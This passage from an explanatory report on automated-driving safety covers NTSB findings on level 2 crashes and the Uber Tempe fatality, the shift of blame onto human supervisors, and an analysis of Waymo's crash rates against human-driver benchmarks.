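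NTSB gave the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes and attributed it partly to overreliance on the automation. It also listed the system's inability to detect the stopped car as a contributing factor in San Antonio, and faulted Ford in Philadelphia for letting BlueCruise run so far above the speed limit. San Antonio is better evidence about level 2 because the Philadelphia driver might have crashed in any car. NTSB's finding implies that the San Antonio driver, a sober, experienced owner on a straight, lit road, looked away for longer than he would have dared if he had been steering.

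Emergency braking that worked at these speeds would have helped even if the driver was looking elsewhere. A new US standard requires cars to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph and to at least start braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it braked at the point where a car traveling at 62 mph would need to brake to avoid a collision. In one study the NTSB cites, the estimated chance of a serious or fatal injury is 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

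Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from NTSB. The federal database is a poor basis for comparing manufacturers because some learn of crashes more reliably than others. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total, and Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars automatically notify the company of many serious crashes, while Ford's did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. NTSB thinks this difference in reporting explains much of the gap, and that crashes with level 2 in use are probably undercounted. It asked NHTSA to require automatic notification.

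### Safety operators

The best-known failure of a safety operator happened on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never predicted that she would cross its path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking while its own system was driving. The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the collision. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or to hit her at a lower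 speed.

Uber had removed a second employee from its test cars a few months before the crash and rarely checked how the remaining operator behaved. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency.

A crash rate can't be calculated from a single death, and even a rate from supervised testing would be hard to interpret because it measures the ADS and the operator together. Suppose two test fleets each crash once per million miles. In the first, the ADS makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the operators catch 99% of them. In the second, it makes one every 500,000 miles and the operators catch half. Without operators, the first fleet would crash 100 times per million miles and the second twice.

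A similar problem affects the crash record of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, which started in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, without a steering wheel or pedals. A monitor there can prevent fewer crashes than one in the driver's seat, so the record from that period should be closer to the ADS's own performance, but nobody can tell how much closer without knowing how often the monitors stepped in. In September 2026 Tesla added its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens an audit of how Tesla certified the vehicle, which is separate from how often it crashes.

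### Who gets hurt and who gets blamed

A supervisor risks both injury and prosecution, and can face one without the other. Airbags and a strong body shell reduce only the risk of injury. Both Ford drivers had minor injuries, while three people in or around the stationary cars died. The operator in Tempe was unhurt. In Williston, Florida, in 2016, a driver using Autopilot died when the car went under a lorry that was crossing the road.

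Prosecutors in Arizona decided in 2019 that Uber had no criminal liability for Herzberg's death. The following year a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the court gave her three years' probation. In Philadelphia, prosecutors charged the Ford driver with homicide while driving under the influence. Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

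The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human nearest to a complex automated system absorbs the moral and legal blame when it fails, even if that person had little real control over what happened, and this protects the system and its makers.

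The Tempe case partly fits Elish's argument. Uber's engineers wrote the one-second delay, switched off the factory automatic braking and left one person to do a monotonous job that people are known to do poorly. Only that person faced a criminal charge. But the operator had a simple duty and was watching a programme instead of doing it. Looking up would probably have saved Herzberg or reduced her injuries. Elish's description fits the San Antonio driver better in one respect, because his car had a limitation that its manual did not disclose.

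Civil courts can divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a death in 2019, when a driver using Autopilot reached for his dropped phone and the car ran through a junction. The jury assigned the other two-thirds to the driver, who had admitted that he was not watching the road. It awarded about $243 million against Tesla.

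## Crash records of vehicles that drive without constant supervision

Crash records of level 3 cars could show how often takeovers go wrong outside the laboratory, while those of level 4 cars show how a car performs when nobody on board can take over. So far, only level 4 cars have driven far enough for their records to be very informative.

### Level 3 on the road

Mercedes-Benz and BMW were the only carmakers offering level 3 in Germany, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, and both have left it off their newest models. In January 2026 Mercedes withdrew the only level 3 system for private cars in the United States, as Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*.

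| System | Where it could drive | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | German motorways, up to 95 km/h | Not offered on the facelifted S-Class |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | German motorways, up to 60 km/h | Introduced in 2024; dropped from the 7 Series in its April 2026 facelift |
| Changan and Arcfox cars in China | Set roads in Chongqing (50 km/h) and Beijing (80 km/h) | First permits in December 2025, for trials by designated companies |

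BMW's level 3 system cost €5,110 in Germany and did not work in roadworks or wintry weather, according to BMWBlog. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that both companies apparently found level 3 too expensive for the few situations where drivers could use it. Mercedes is developing a version for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), according to WardsAuto, but has not said when level 3 will return.

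Neither company has published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Even a reliable mileage figure would tell us little about the risk of takeovers, which depends on the number of urgent requests rather than miles driven. Suppose 5,000 cars each drive 1,000 miles a year at level 3 and each issue one urgent request in that time. Together they cover five million miles but produce only 5,000 urgent takeovers. If none of these ends in a crash, the true risk per takeover could still be as high as 3 in 5,000 (the 3 is explained below). At that risk, a million such cars would have 600 takeover crashes a year.

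Most of this driving was also in slow traffic. A crash-free record at 60 km/h would not show that the 10-second transition demand is long enough at 130 km/h.

### Matching driverless cars with human drivers

Nearly all the usable level 4 evidence comes from Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other US companies must report crashes but do not publish their driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate those companies' crash rates.

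A fair comparison starts with place. Crashes per mile are more frequent in dense city centres than in suburbs, and robotaxis go where their passengers want to go. Researchers therefore estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles:

expected crashes = sum over all areas of (driverless miles in the area × human crash rate there)

In a hypothetical city, human drivers crash five times per million miles in the centre and twice in the suburbs. If they drive a fifth of their miles in the centre, their city-wide average is 2.6. A robotaxi that drives three-fifths of its miles there would crash 3.8 times per million miles if it matched human drivers in each area. If it crashes 2.6 times instead, its rate equals the human average for the city but is 32% lower than that of humans driving the same mix of areas.

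Road type matters too, as it does at level 2. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets, so its human benchmark leaves out freeways.

Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes can nearly double a crash rate. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make a robotaxi that crashes as often as the average human-driven vehicle look almost twice as dangerous.

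People also leave many crashes unreported, including an estimated 32% of those with injuries, while robotaxi companies must report every alleged injury to the federal regulator. To correct for this, researchers divide the human injury-crash rate by 1 − 0.32, which raises it by 47%. The 32% estimate is national, and reporting habits may differ between cities.

The last choice is which outcome to count. Minor collisions are common, but companies and private drivers report them very differently. Deaths are almost always recorded, but they are rare. Injuries and airbag deployments are a reasonable compromise, and Waymo uses both.

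### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company released it in September, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The counts below are calculated from Waymo's percentages. The intervals are based on those counts and on the assumption that the human benchmark is exact.

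| Outcome | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These figures include every crash in which a moving Waymo car made contact, regardless of who was at fault. They also include injuries to anyone inside or outside the car. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

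The serious-injury result depends on very few crashes. Waymo takes the severity from police reports and records it as unknown if it cannot get a report in time. Two additional serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction only from 95% to 91%.

The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, from 169 for human drivers to 88 for Waymo, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. An ADS can avoid running into the car in front, but it has less control over whether an inattentive driver hits it from behind.

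### Who has checked the results

Waymo's own researchers developed most of the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles and reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Peer reviewers can catch flaws in the method, but they do not normally audit a company's crash files.

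The most independent check comes from IIHS, which insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each incident. They did not estimate how many crashes people fail to report. After removing duplicates and events that did not qualify, they had 736 crashes involving several companies' level 4 vehicles, and judged 159 possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

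| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate divided by human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Running into the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| A vehicle behind running into it | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

Overall, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but the cyclist result is too uncertain to show benefit or harm. Waymo's larger, later dataset has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected, so the fleet has probably reduced the risk to cyclists too.

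The study's funding and judgements were independent of Waymo, but its mileage data came from the company, since only Waymo knows how far its cars drove. Two of the three IIHS authors had worked with Waymo staff on a published checklist for studies of this kind. The three judged subjectively which crashes people would report, but they counted every "maybe" against Waymo, and police had some recorded role in only 42% of the "maybe" cases.

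Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo on two studies comparing its liability insurance claims with those of human drivers. In the first, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. In the second, which covered 25.3 million miles, it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Liability claims mainly reflect crashes for which someone held Waymo responsible. If another driver hits a stopped Waymo, the claim would normally go to that driver's insurer.

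To account for vehicle age, the larger Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with only cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic emergency braking. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, according to Waymo (2024). Swiss Re supplied the claims data for human drivers, but Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so it is not an outside audit.

Companies' crash reports can be incomplete. General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise did not fully report a 2023 crash in San Francisco, in which its car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. In its defence, Waymo says that federal law requires it to report injuries and airbag deployments, and that it publishes the case numbers so that others can repeat the analysis. This makes it hard to hide a serious crash, but outsiders still have to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

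### How much depends on the benchmark

For human drivers in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS calculated a benchmark of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably reflects location, because the IIHS figure includes Oakland and the suburbs, and Waymo's gives more weight to the streets its cars use most.

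Comparing Waymo's latest injury rate with the IIHS benchmark is deliberately harsh on Waymo. The comparison includes every alleged injury in a Waymo crash but only police-reported injuries for human drivers, and it compares Waymo's city driving with human driving across a whole metropolitan area. Even so, Waymo's rate is 47% lower in San Francisco and 55% lower across all the cities. The choice of benchmark therefore greatly affects the size of Waymo's advantage but does not account for all of it.

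Critics also object that an average driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. No public source records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. If their rate were half the average, they would have had about 512 injury crashes over Waymo's miles, and Waymo's 183 would still be 64% lower. The average is the right comparison for judging the effect of replacing ordinary traffic with robotaxis, but it is less suitable for judging whether a company has done everything it reasonably could.

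Empty cars also make Waymo's injury rate look lower. Nobody was in 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample. A known or possible injury occurred in 45% of the crashes involving occupied cars and 19% of those involving empty ones. If the empty cars had carried people and their crashes had caused injuries at the same rate, the number of injury crashes would have risen from 21 to about 29, and Waymo's rate would have been about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Airbag deployments are a useful check because airbags also deploy in empty Waymos, and Waymo's airbag results are about as favourable as its injury results.

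### How many miles before deaths are informative

If fatal events happen independently at a rate λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3. A fleet with no deaths in n miles can therefore be 95% confident that its true rate is below

3/n

According to NHTSA's early estimates, about 1.1 people died on US roads in 2025 for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles (3/0.000000011) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than that.

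This national figure counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, so it is not quite the right benchmark. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles on ordinary roads in Waymo's metropolitan areas, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Using this higher benchmark halves the distance needed. The table also covers the case where the fleet has some fatal crashes.

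| Fatal events so far | Miles needed at 1.1 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 273 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 705 million | 352 million |

Waymo vehicles have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit and killed the rider. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements in fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo had only these two by June 2026, the difference would be encouraging but inconclusive, since human drivers at that rate would have two or fewer by chance about 6% of the time.

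Neither crash suggests that the ADS drove badly, but leaving both out would bias the comparison unless researchers also removed blameless drivers from the human figures. Waymo does not publish a separate fatality comparison because it considers its mileage too low for one.

Proving a large reduction takes much longer than proving some reduction. A fleet would need to drive about 680 million miles without a fatal involvement to show that it had at least 80% fewer than human drivers. Simulation can provide useful evidence in the meantime. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its ADS. The ADS avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These reconstructions test the ADS on familiar kinds of crash but cannot reveal new kinds that only an ADS would cause.

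### Old miles and new software

Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software, so the average could be good even if a recent version performed poorly. However, the company had driven only 96 million miles by June 2025, according to Understanding AI, so almost two-thirds of the total came in the following year.

From April to June 2026, Waymo's fleet drove about 51 million miles and had about 27 injury crashes, 83% fewer than the 161 expected from its benchmark. This reduction is similar to the overall figure. These estimates come from comparing the latest results with Waymo's previous release, which covered driving through March, and they are approximate because Waymo recalculates its benchmark as its cars move into new areas.

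A quarterly figure can still miss a fault that lasts a few weeks. At 51 million miles a quarter, the fleet has two or three injury crashes a week. If an update doubled the rate, the fleet would have about five a week, which could easily happen by chance. The company would need roughly a month of crash data to be reasonably sure, so it has to test each update before release and investigate near misses afterwards.

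The results do not extend to other companies either. An ADS with the same level number may have worse sensors, software or maintenance.

### Failures before anyone is hurt

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. Fortune reported that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

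Waymo's safety figures could not have revealed this problem, because they exclude freeways and nobody crashed. It still endangered road workers, who rely on closures to keep traffic away from them. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A recall is evidence of a defect but does not measure how often vehicles crash, so a recalled fleet can still be safer than human drivers on average.

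A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how hard it is to judge individual crashes. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road from behind a stopped SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

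Waymo said that its car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Reacting faster is a plausible advantage, because at 17 mph a car travels 7.6 metres during a human reaction time of one second but needs only 3.6 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s².

That comparison assumes the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. A careful driver who saw parents dropping off children might have slowed to 10 mph, at which the braking distance is 1.2 metres. The ADS may therefore have reacted very well after approaching too fast. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the collision.

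### Who bears the risk without a supervisor

Removing the supervisor from the car spares that person the risk of injury and prosecution. It also prevents mistakes by inattentive supervisors. Passengers and people outside the car are still at risk, and those outside never agreed to take part. However, Waymo's record suggests that its cars are much less likely than human drivers to hurt them.

Total risk also depends on how many miles robotaxis drive. Waymo's injury rate per mile is 18% of the human benchmark. If a robotaxi drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, its injury crashes per passenger mile would double to 36% of the benchmark, still a large reduction. But a trip that replaces a walk or a bus ride, or that nobody would otherwise have made, adds vehicle miles without removing a human driver from the road.

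Designers, mechanics and remote staff can still make errors when a car has no driver. Designers decide, for example, how fast a car should pass a school at drop-off time. Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious recent crashes and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. Remote staff can turn a correct stop into an illegal manoeuvre, as in the Austin school-bus incident. In Santa Monica, a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, tasks that a driver at the scene would normally do.

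These design errors affect every car with the same software, whereas a tired driver endangers the people near one car. If an error appears once in a million miles, an American who drives 13,500 miles a year would encounter it about once in 74 years. A fleet that drives 51 million miles a quarter would encounter it about four times a week. The company therefore has many more chances to find the error and can correct it in every car at once, but the error will recur until it does.
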